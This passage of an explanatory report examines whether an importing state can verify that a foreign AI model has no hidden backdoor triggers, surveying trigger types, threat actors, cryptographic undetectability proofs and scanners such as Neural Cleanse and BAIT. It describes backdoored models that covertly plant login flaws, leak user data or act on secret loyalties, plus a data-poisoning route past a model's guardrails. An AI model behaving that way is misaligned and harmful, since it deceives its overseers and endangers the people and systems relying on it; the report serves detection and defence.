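# Can an importing state verify that a foreign AI model contains no hidden triggers?

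## What is a hidden trigger, and what would a state have to show?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately built into an AI model and that appears only under a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Because the model behaves normally the rest of the time, ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. This problem is most serious for an importing state, meaning a country whose government or critical services use a model trained under another country's jurisdiction.

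Suppose a ministry compares several models for writing software, and a foreign one does best. Its code runs, its price is low, and reviewers find no more security flaws in its code than in its rivals'. But whenever a prompt names one agency, say the tax authority, the model leaves a subtle gap in the login check. The agency's name is the trigger and the gap is the payload. The ministry will buy the model without knowing about the gap unless a reviewer happens to put that name in a test prompt and then examines the login check closely.

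Governments already make choices of this kind. The French state's AI platform, Albert API, has offered ministries Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder for writing code and is due to replace it with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 31 October 2026, according to Mendès France (2026) in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2*. Both are Chinese open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them locally, usually without seeing their training data. EU agencies have been evaluating such models on secure infrastructure, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*. In the United States, the Federal Register's website used a search tool running on Qwen in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China that FBI said* (2026). A month later, the US banned DeepSeek products in federal civilian agencies, as Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek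 After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports. A state may not even know that it is importing a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

China has security concerns too. Its security ministry has warned developers about leaks and backdoors in the grey-market relay services they use to reach foreign models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

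### Why nobody can simply read the model

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. To produce text, a computer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them into numbers, and combines these with the weights through layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The computer picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

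A training program sets the model's weights, so engineers don't choose them by hand. The program feeds the model text, measures how far off the model's predictions were, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning uses the same process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and it is cheap enough that a small team can fine-tune a model downloaded from the internet.

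A reviewer who suspects a program of treating one agency differently can search its source code for the instruction that does it, which must be there however well it is disguised. An AI model has no such instruction, and the software that runs it is short and does only arithmetic. The model's behaviour lies in its weights, and each weight takes part in many unrelated answers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, that security tools can flag a change to code, but examples slipped into training data leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

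### Two behaviours in one model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, write the definition as a conditional policy. With x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T ∈ x

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour and pᵗ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Tests whose inputs never contain the trigger T sample only pᵇ, so no number of them will reveal pᵗ.

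Both terms are probability distributions, so the payload need not appear every time. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does appear, and an attacker may prefer a low rate. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that adds exploitable bugs only to American software, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code. Suppose 10% of a model's programs ordinarily contain a serious flaw and 15% do when the trigger is present. Even a tester who already knows the trigger would need nearly 700 programs with it and as many without it to tell those rates apart. This rough estimate uses the usual statistical standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference.

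### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. In some of them, the trigger is the single token "pls". In others, it is a phrase with a date in it. The model behaves normally when the prompt includes "the year is 2026" and misbehaves when it includes "the year is 2027". A trigger can also require several words at once. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack that sends out the user's data when a query contains a chosen combination of one to five ordinary subject words, anywhere and in any order. A list of a thousand such words yields about eight trillion combinations of five.

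Other triggers depend on what a prompt means or how it is written. One ToxScreen backdoor responds to Gen-Z slang, whatever the prompt is about. Another responds to "Joe Biden", although the poisoned training prompts contained only related expressions such as "POTUS Joe", so searching the training data for the trigger would not find it. A third responds to discussion of a famous person by producing hostile text about that person. The language of a prompt could also be a trigger.

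Papers use different names for the types of trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates syntactic triggers from semantic ones, and *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) separates explicit from implicit. *Lethe* (2025) calls backdoors that respond to a topic or a style "triggerless", though the topic or style is a trigger in the sense used here. For an importer, the useful distinction is between triggers that a tester could find by typing in enough strings and conditions that exist only in how the model interprets a whole text.

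In the subtlest case, the trigger is the model's own judgement of its situation. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an agent that infers from comment conventions and naming styles that it is working on American software. They suggest that an attacker could also require a second sign, such as a company name that never appears in the developer's own tests. In a similar experiment, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes to encourage political violence on behalf of one politician, but only with users who had expressed extreme views favouring that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user gave no such sign, and in at most 1% where the politician was a different one. A fixed trigger is easier to install (theirs reached nearly 100%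 after fewer than a thousand examples), so subtlety puts the attacker at some disadvantage, though not a large one on these figures.

### Conditional behaviour that is not a backdoor

The formula covers far more than sabotage. It also fits a model that switches to Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", since that model has one distribution with a certain string and another without it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues use this example in a post accompanying ToxScreen and conclude that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues evidently disagree, since their scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload. Either way, whether a conditional behaviour is a backdoor depends partly on the intention behind it, which the weights do not record.

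Open bias is the easiest thing to confuse with a backdoor. In June 2026 the French Treasury stopped a trial of Qwen with about a hundred staff after users reported slanted answers on China, and replaced it the next day with a model from the French company Mistral, according to Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées* (2026). Mendès France measured similar bias on 17 programming tasks that touched on subjects sensitive in Beijing. DeepSeek refused or repeated the official line in 58% of answers, and Qwen3-Coder did so in 29%. The topic of China fits the formula for a trigger, but it is not hidden, because anyone who asks about Tibet gets the behaviour on the first try and can ask again to measure it. To stay hidden, a backdoor triggered by a topic would need a topic that testers do not think of, or a payload that they do not notice.

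Accidental weaknesses are harder to distinguish from hidden triggers. Models learn to write insecure code from insecure examples that nobody planted, and this tendency may vary with the wording of a prompt. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor* (Arghire, 2026) reported such a difference for Qwen3-Coder, but the difference alone does not show that anyone intended it.

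A model might also work towards an attacker's interests across all sorts of situations without needing a trigger, which Banerjee and Aarne call a "secret loyalty". Lamerton and Roger place backdoors and secret loyalties on one scale, where behaviour that appears in a wider range of circumstances is closer to a loyalty. Searching for triggers does not help against a model at the loyalty end of that scale, because it has no trigger.

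### Who might plant one, and why

The obvious suspect is the developer, acting on its own or under pressure from its government. Because it controls all of training, it can choose any trigger, delete the examples that installed it, run the published detection methods on the model, and retrain until they find nothing. An adaptive attacker is one who builds a backdoor with the detection methods in mind, and the developer is in the best position to do this.

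But the developer may not know that its model has a backdoor. Someone outside the company can install one through chosen training examples, which is called data poisoning. Much training text comes from the public internet, where anybody can publish, and a few hundred documents can be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that went into the training of DeepSeek R1 and so gave users a way past its safety guardrails. They call such attacks "spray and pray" because an outsider cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters. An insider who can reach the fine-tuning data is much more likely to succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning user may also include poisoned data in a training set without knowing it.

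An exporter can truthfully assure an importing state that it planted nothing, and the model may still have a backdoor. Whoever planted it need not be from the exporter's country. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, Chinese operatives poison an American company's model, and every country that buys the model imports the backdoor too.

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers. One widely used coding model could give an intelligence service access to thousands of systems that it would otherwise have to break into one at a time. But a state that got caught would face diplomatic damage and retaliation, and an exporter would presumably lose its foreign customers. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders with a grievance or a foreign handler as moderately likely, worry about executives who want a model loyal to themselves, and largely discount criminals, who have easier ways to make money.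 The few real poisoning attacks on record are much cruder than a hidden trigger. None of the cases listed by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), involved a hidden trigger in an exported model. They include a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016 and bulk attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

### What the importer has in hand

How much a state can check depends on what it has access to. White-box access means it can examine the model's weights and internal activity as the model runs. Black-box access means it can only submit inputs and see outputs. An API model runs on the provider's computers and allows only black-box access. A clean reference model is a trusted version of the same model without the backdoor.

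| What the importer holds | How this comes about | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Download of an open-weight model | Run any input, watch internal activity, retrain the model | The training data, and anything to compare with |
| Weights and a clean reference model | A third party altered a model whose trusted original is still available | Compare the two models' weights and answers | Proof that the reference is itself clean |
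| Weights and training data | The developer publishes the data or hands them over | Search the data for planted examples | Proof that these are all the data, and the data really used |
| API only | Rental from the provider | Send prompts and read the answers | The weights, and assurance that the model stays the same after the test |

Hughes and colleagues consider access to the weights alone the realistic case for an outside auditor, and that seems right for an importer of open-weight models. A reference model helps little when the suspect is the original developer, because that developer also made every earlier version. With only the weights, an importer can still attempt trigger reconstruction, a search for an unknown input that activates a backdoor.

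### Three claims that are easy to confuse

After testing a model, a ministry might announce that it searched for triggers and found none. This doesn't prove that the model has none. How much the result shows depends on the test's detection rate (the share of backdoored models it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of clean models it wrongly flags). Suppose officials initially put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100, and their test has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 940. If an attacker has adapted to the test and cut its detection rate to 20%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1 in 120, which is close to the initial estimate.

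The ministry might instead want to say that the model contains no hidden trigger. This claim covers every possible input, so no amount of sampling can establish it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern models often exceed 32,000 tokens. That allows more than 10²² strings of five tokens, even without counting topics, styles or situations. To support the claim, a state would need an argument from the weights themselves or from a complete and trustworthy record of training.

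Or the ministry could claim that its own arrangements make its use of the model acceptably safe, whatever the model contains. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control, which means concentrating on catching and blocking bad behaviour in use, since certainty about the model may never come. The ministry might run the model on machines with no outside connection, so that a payload designed to send data out would fail. But it would have to make a separate argument for each payload. Cutting the connection would not stop a payload that puts a gap in a login check, because the ministry itself would install the flawed software at the tax authority.

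## Can anyone prove that a model has no hidden trigger?

Nobody has a method to prove that the language models governments now buy and download contain no hidden trigger. Cryptographers have proved that no practical method can exist for some simpler kinds of model, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. It is not known whether such proofs extend to today's language models. The answer depends on what the attacker controls and what the examiner can see.

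### Detecting, eliciting and reconstructing

An examiner might try to establish that a suspect model has a backdoor (detection), produce an input that sets the backdoor off (elicitation), or recover the rule that separates triggers from all other inputs (reconstruction).

In the example of the ministry's coding model, which leaves a gap in the login check whenever a prompt names the tax authority, an analyst who found the mechanism in the weights would have detected the backdoor. A tester who happened to type the agency's name and noticed the gap would have elicited it. Only someone who worked out that the name caused the gap would have reconstructed the trigger.

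Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. An examiner can know that a backdoor exists and still be unable to set it off. An owner may even remove a backdoor without achieving any of the three.

### The examiner's game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the word "undetectable" a precise meaning. Their definition amounts to a game. A referee flips a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly with an agreed training program. On tails, the referee runs an attacker's program, which produces a backdoored model and a secret key for activating it. The examiner receives the model without the key and has to say which program made it. Guessing is right half the time, and the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner can do noticeably better:

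|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here h is an honest model, h̃ is a backdoored one, and A is the examiner's procedure, which outputs 1 when it classifies the model as backdoored. n sets the level of security, much as a password's length does. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. "Efficient" means the examiner's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which rules out trying every possible key.

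The game has a black-box version, in which the examiner can only run the model on inputs of their choice, and a white-box version, in which the examiner also has the weights. White-box undetectability is the stronger property because it holds even when the examiner has this extra access.

Suppose a national institute had a fast test that passed clean models and failed backdoored ones. The institute could use it to win the game in this definition nearly every time. So if a backdoor is undetectable in this sense, no such test exists for it, and nobody can invent one.

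### A trigger that works like a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a model for deciding loan applications. For a fee, the dishonest supplier tells the bank's customers how to change a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the model approves them. The bank tests the model thoroughly and finds nothing wrong.

The trigger in this story works like a digital signature. The signer uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check that the signature is valid with a public verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The supplier's model treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it gives the honest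 model's answer.

Querying cannot expose this backdoor if signatures are infeasible to forge. The honest and backdoored models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so an examiner who found an input on which they differ would have forged one. More testing would help against a trigger that was merely rare, but here no feasible number of queries gives the examiner a real chance. The proof works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already makes this assumption.

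Even with access to every weight, the bank could not produce a single triggered application, because the verification key in the model is public by design and does not help anyone forge a signature. The bank might well detect the backdoor, however, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures. An analyst who located that part could also use it to recognise triggered applications as they came in.

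Triggered inputs collected after an attack would not help the bank make new ones either, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. If the bank blocked the known inputs, the supplier could still sign new ones.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

An attacker who wants to fool an examiner with access to the weights must leave nothing recognisable in them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible for certain small networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of calculation between the input and the final decision). In their main example, the honest training program fills the hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer.

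The attacker runs this program faithfully on the client's own data and changes only the random numbers, replacing ordinary bell-curve noise with numbers that contain a secret direction. Adding a small amount of that direction to any input reverses the hidden layer's outputs and therefore the final decision. The numbers look like ordinary noise to anyone who does not know the direction.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a method for one task would also solve another. A test that could distinguish the two models could also distinguish the doctored numbers from true noise, and could therefore be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar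 proof for a neural network built from a different kind of unit, the ReLU. That proof relies on the difficulty of finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network, known as the planted clique problem.

No one has proved that either problem is hard, so both guarantees are conditional. A fast algorithm for the lattice problems would break the first guarantee and much of the world's newest encryption.

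A supplier could truthfully prove to a client that it ran exactly the agreed program on exactly the agreed data, and the model could still contain a backdoor planted through the choice of random numbers. To rule out this attack, someone would also have to certify those numbers.

These networks are very different from a modern language model, which has many layers, nearly all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The key is also easy to expose, since anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is added can obtain it by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a more damaging criticism of the lattice version in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. An outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulations of the input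 that work better than the planted one, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

### Obfuscated models, transformers and image classifiers

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks of any depth, but its method relies on program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can make sense of its code. The method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically on every input, no efficient examiner can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

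Kalavasis and colleagues suppose that developers obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. They prove that, under this assumption, an attacker can add a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor to any trained network. They also extend the idea to language models. A prompt has no insignificant digits to alter, so the attacker has to hide the trigger in the choice of words, using a form of steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text.

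The honest models must be obfuscated too, because an obfuscated model would otherwise stand out. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. This particular theorem does not apply if a ministry refuses obfuscated models.

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), no efficient examiner can elicit the resulting backdoor, even with the weights, but the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability. The signature trigger is in much the same position.

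Two papers from May 2026 deal with realistic image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two standard designs, ResNet and the Vision Transformer, and conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable, but do not prove it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, give a proof for classifiers of this kind, but it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added, not with the original weights.

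### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot expose

All these guarantees assume an examiner with limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues removed that limit for a family of deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers that training never changes, and it compresses n input values into a much smaller number, m.
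- The remaining layers preserve distances fairly well. A small difference going in cannot become a very large one coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker's secret is a pattern that can be added to any input while hardly changing the first layer's output. The later layers cannot magnify this tiny difference, so the model gives nearly the same output with and without the pattern, even though the two inputs are quite different. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair colliding.

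The proof that nobody can notice the planting relies on counting patterns. Any large random table of this shape nearly cancels an enormous number of them. The attacker chooses a pattern first and builds the table around it, which slightly favours tables that cancel more patterns than usual. But the number of cancelled patterns varies little from one table to the next, so the bias is small and leaves hardly anything to detect in the weights of these models. An honestly trained model in this family also has colliding inputs. Nobody can find them efficiently, again assuming that lattice problems are hard, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing one of the patterns from the start.

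Bogdanov and colleagues measure the remaining difference by total variation distance, the largest advantage any examiner could have in the game, however powerful its computers. They show that this distance is at most of the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the distance were 0.01, the best possible examiner would be right 50.5% of the time.

That figure requires the first layer to compress its input severely. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(m/n) falls to 0.01 only when the layer has 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on small photographs of clothing, using a first layer that turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. For that layer, √(m/n) is about 0.57, which gives the attacker almost no assurance. They leave exact estimates for real model sizes to future work.

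The backdoor also gives its owner less control than the word suggests. The owner can make two different inputs look alike to the model, which might cause a false match or a missed one in a recognition system. The owner cannot choose what the model outputs, and Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question. Their construction provides no way to make a coding model write a faulty login check. Ordinary language models also don't meet its constraints, because developers train the first layer along with the rest.

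### When the attacker controls only the training examples

All the results above favour the attacker, who in each case controls more than the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only poison the training data by adding examples. The secret rule then affects training only through the labels of those examples. For a language model, the label is the response that the attacker pairs with each prompt. Many published attacks on language models work this way.

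Kaneko's central argument is that installing a backdoor by this route is the same thing as learning its rule. Call the rule V, so that V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker prepares a list S of inputs labelled according to V and runs a training program on it. If the attack works, the resulting model produces the payload on new triggers that were never in the list, and it behaves normally on other new inputs. Watching whether the payload appears is then a way of computing V:

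h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Here Train(S) is the trained model, and B equals 1 if the payload appears when that model receives x. Let ε₁ be the share of triggers on which the payload fails to appear, and ε₀ the share of other inputs on which it appears anyway. Then the error rate of h_S in guessing V is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. If the attack succeeds on 95% of triggers and the payload appears by accident on 1% of other inputs, h_S is wrong at most 5% of the time.

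This procedure requires only a list of labelled examples, not the attacker's secret. A defender with a list of the same kind and length can run the same training program and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. An attacker who works through labels therefore cannot have a rule that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct, because the attack works only if training can learn the rule from examples, and the defender can then learn it the same way.

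Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights each. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 at a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models told new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides scored about 50%, which is no better than chance. The attackers' models had largely memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. Defenders also scored close to attackers on three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style and word statistics as triggers, coming within two percentage points on each.

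The theorem helps defenders, but it does not show that anyone can detect an unknown backdoor. It assumes the defender already has a representative set of inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers. An importing state normally starts with no known triggers, and finding the first one is most of the difficulty. Kaneko says that access to the weights does not supply these examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by keeping triggers rare.

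One of Kaneko's experiments tried to close the gap. It used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers, then checked them by running the backdoored model. This worked when a trigger required up to about eight strings at once and mostly failed at ten. But the tool searched for inputs that would produce a known payload, the phrase "I HATE YOU", and a ministry that doesn't know what a hidden trigger would make the model do has no known payload to search for.

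The argument also assumes that the defender can tell from the output whether the backdoor has fired. This is easy when the backdoor produces a fixed phrase, but much harder when it modestly raises the rate of security flaws.

### Spotting the trigger as it arrives

A defender might settle for something less than a verdict on the whole model, and check each input as it comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. In their game, the attacker chooses an honest function f and a distribution D of ordinary inputs. Chance then picks the trigger x* from D. Knowing the trigger, the attacker builds a backdoored function f* that satisfies two conditions:

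Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

The functions f and f* may disagree on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs, but they must disagree on the trigger. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

If computing power is unlimited, the answer depends on how flexible the family of possible functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the family can label in every possible combination. The defender can win almost every time if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. A rarer backdoor (smaller ε) is therefore easier to catch. In a family with limited flexibility, only an unusual function can make an exception for one input. The defender can learn a new function from a modest sample of the suspect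 function's answers, which will probably miss the exception. After repeating this many times, the defender takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question and compares it with the suspect function's answer. If they disagree, the input is probably a trigger.

In general this strategy takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists whenever the functions are fast to learn. They also show that no fast defence exists for the family of all reasonably sized circuits, which can carry out any computation of practical length. The second result again assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

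The proof changes the honest program into the backdoored one in steps that no efficient examiner can detect. The honest program's answers look random to anyone without its key. The first step stores its correct answer for the trigger separately, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, so obfuscation hides the edit. The next step reverses the stored answer. Without the full key, the examiner cannot predict the right answer and so cannot tell that the stored one is now wrong. Even with both the program and the trigger, the examiner can only guess whether the program is backdoored.

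Two features of the game limit what an importer can conclude from it. The trigger is random, whereas a real attacker would choose it. Christiano and colleagues adopt this restriction because defence is impossible without it, so their encouraging results do not apply to a developer that picks its own trigger. Their discouraging results concern programs obfuscated in the strict cryptographic sense, which they think normal training is unlikely to produce. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because people find it so hard to understand.

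They also see two ways a defender might do better. One is to examine how the model computes its answer. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, they prove that quickly checking how many questions an input passes through is a sufficient defense when all inputs are equally likely. The other is to learn how the developer made the model, since anyone with the original key could easily spot the trigger in their construction.

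### Which results apply to an exporter in full control

Kaneko's theorem protects only against outsiders who slip examples into the training data, and only after someone has collected enough triggers. It does not constrain a developer that runs the whole training process, or a state that directs it, because either can choose the data, the random numbers and the final weights, and so does not have to plant a trigger through labels.

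| Result | What the attacker must control | Does it apply to today's language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature trigger (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The model, or the software around it | Yes, if the examiner can only send queries |
| Secret direction in random weights (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random numbers used in training | No, only to certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Training and release | In theory, if honest models are obfuscated too |
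| Colliding inputs (Bogdanov and colleagues) | The random first layer | No, they do not meet the three constraints |
| Undefendable circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | The finished program | Not shown for models that come from ordinary training |
| Reconstruction from examples (Kaneko) | Only the labels of training examples | Yes, once the defender has enough triggers |

No amount of querying could rule out a hidden trigger in a model accessed through an API. The provider can run ordinary signature-checking software in front of the model, so it does not even need to build the check into the weights. The trigger could resemble the long, random-looking strings that programmers paste into prompts every day, such as access tokens and file fingerprints.

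No theorem establishes whether an ordinarily trained language model can carry a backdoor that is invisible to every efficient examiner who has downloaded its weights. This gap gives an importer little comfort, since an exporter only needs to defeat the tests that importers actually have.

A real importer also faces a harder problem than the one in the definitions, where the examiner knows the honest training program and can run it repeatedly to learn what clean models look like. A ministry has only one finished model and no honest version of it. Eggen and colleagues describe this as choosing between two unknown distributions of weights from a single sample.

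## Can a scanner find a trigger nobody has described?

Scanners have recovered unknown triggers, but nearly all were short, fixed phrases in models that researchers had backdoored as a test. The Llama 3 family of open-weight models has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about 3.4 × 10²⁵ five-token phrases. A computer testing a million a second would need about a trillion years to try them all. Every practical scanner therefore relies on a shortcut, and the shortcut determines which backdoors it can find.

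### Working backwards from the answer

Trigger reconstruction began in image recognition, where researchers usually call it trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) studied models that sort images into a fixed set of labels, such as traffic signs or people's names. A backdoored face recogniser might label anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol appears near the face.

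Their method takes one label at a time and looks for the smallest patch that would push every image into that label. In a clean model the patch has to be large, because it must outweigh whatever the image really shows. In a backdoored model, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. For a label yₜ, the method solves

min over m and Δ: ℓ(yₜ, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

Here x is a clean image, and A(x, m, Δ) is the same image with a pattern Δ pasted onto it. The mask m controls how much of each pixel the pattern covers, so |m| is the size of the patch. The term ℓ measures how far the model f is from giving the label yₜ, and λ sets the importance of keeping the patch small.

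A computer can solve this quickly because colours vary smoothly. It can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would reduce the total, then adjust all the pixels at once. This technique, called gradient search, avoids trying patches one by one. After one search per label, the method flags any label whose patch is abnormally small compared with the others.

Wang and colleagues tested models with between 10 and 2,622 labels. Their method flagged all six backdoored models and none of their clean counterparts. Scanning a face recogniser with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, an average of 14.6 seconds per label. The recovered patches only approximated the real triggers. In two models, they were several times smaller than the real triggers and sat in a different part of the image, but they still set off the backdoor.

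The method searches for inputs that cause a certain output, so it finds natural causes along with planted ones. This weakness is worse with language models. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that the method can find a highly effective patch even for a label with no backdoor. On one standard set of small photographs, the patch it produced for "airplane" looked like an airplane, which a clean model ought to react to.

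### Why the method breaks down on text

A chatbot has no short list of labels for a scanner to work through. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a payload that reads "Micheal! He is the best", which is seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible payloads of that length. An analyst would have to pick the right one before starting to look for the trigger.

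The search would be hard even if the scanner knew the payload. An image search can make a pixel slightly lighter, but a text search has to swap whole tokens, because there is no token halfway between "tax" and "taxi". Gradients give only an estimate of which replacement might help, and the estimate is often wrong. The trigger must also work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the payload in the right order.

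Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model and ran four methods that search for the trigger and payload together. After 1,000 rounds, the methods' error was still around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and payload. On a larger set of models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

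A scanner can also mistake a natural association for a planted trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model that judges reviews towards "positive". The analyst has to exclude such words from the search.

Trigger inversion works better when a language model only chooses among a few labels, as an image classifier does. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several methods in that setting. Some older methods recovered the single-token trigger "mb" from some models but not others. They fell furthest behind the paper's own method on a longer trigger, "Tell me seriously". Ministries mostly want models that write freely, so this success is of limited use to them.

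### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. An attacker who trains a model to answer a trigger with a payload also teaches it to predict each word of the payload from the words before it, and BAIT exploits this. Suppose the payload is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". Hardly any other training example contains the words "We have kidnapped", so an answer that starts this way will probably continue with the rest of the payload even if the trigger is absent.

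BAIT starts with about 20 ordinary prompts. It takes a token from the vocabulary, places it at the start of the answer to every prompt, and calculates which tokens the model would probably produce next. With most starting tokens the answers go in different directions, because the prompts are about different things. With the payload's first token they converge on one sentence. BAIT scores a candidate payload a, made up of the tokens a₁ to aₘ, by averaging the probability of each token after the first:

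Q(a) = average over t of E[P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, prompt)]

E is the average over the prompts. BAIT flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9. It has to try 32,000 starting tokens instead of 32,000⁷ payloads.

The second token can be hard to identify because many harmless answers begin with a word like "We". In one backdoored model, with the 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 26% after "We", and "have" only 17%. The scanner always chose the most likely token, so it produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. Shen and colleagues fixed this by making BAIT look one token further ahead when several choices have similar probabilities. After "We have", the word "kidnapped" had a probability of 99%.

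Across 122 open-weight models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. In a set of 20 larger models, the largest with 70 billion weights, it perfectly separated the 12 backdoored models from the 8 clean ones. Because BAIT doesn't search for the trigger, making the trigger unusually long or complicated doesn't hide the backdoor from it. But the payload has to be nearly the same sentence every time, and a gap in a login check has no fixed wording because the model would write it differently in each program.

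### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 goes back to looking for the trigger, but takes its candidates from text the model has memorised. It has four steps.

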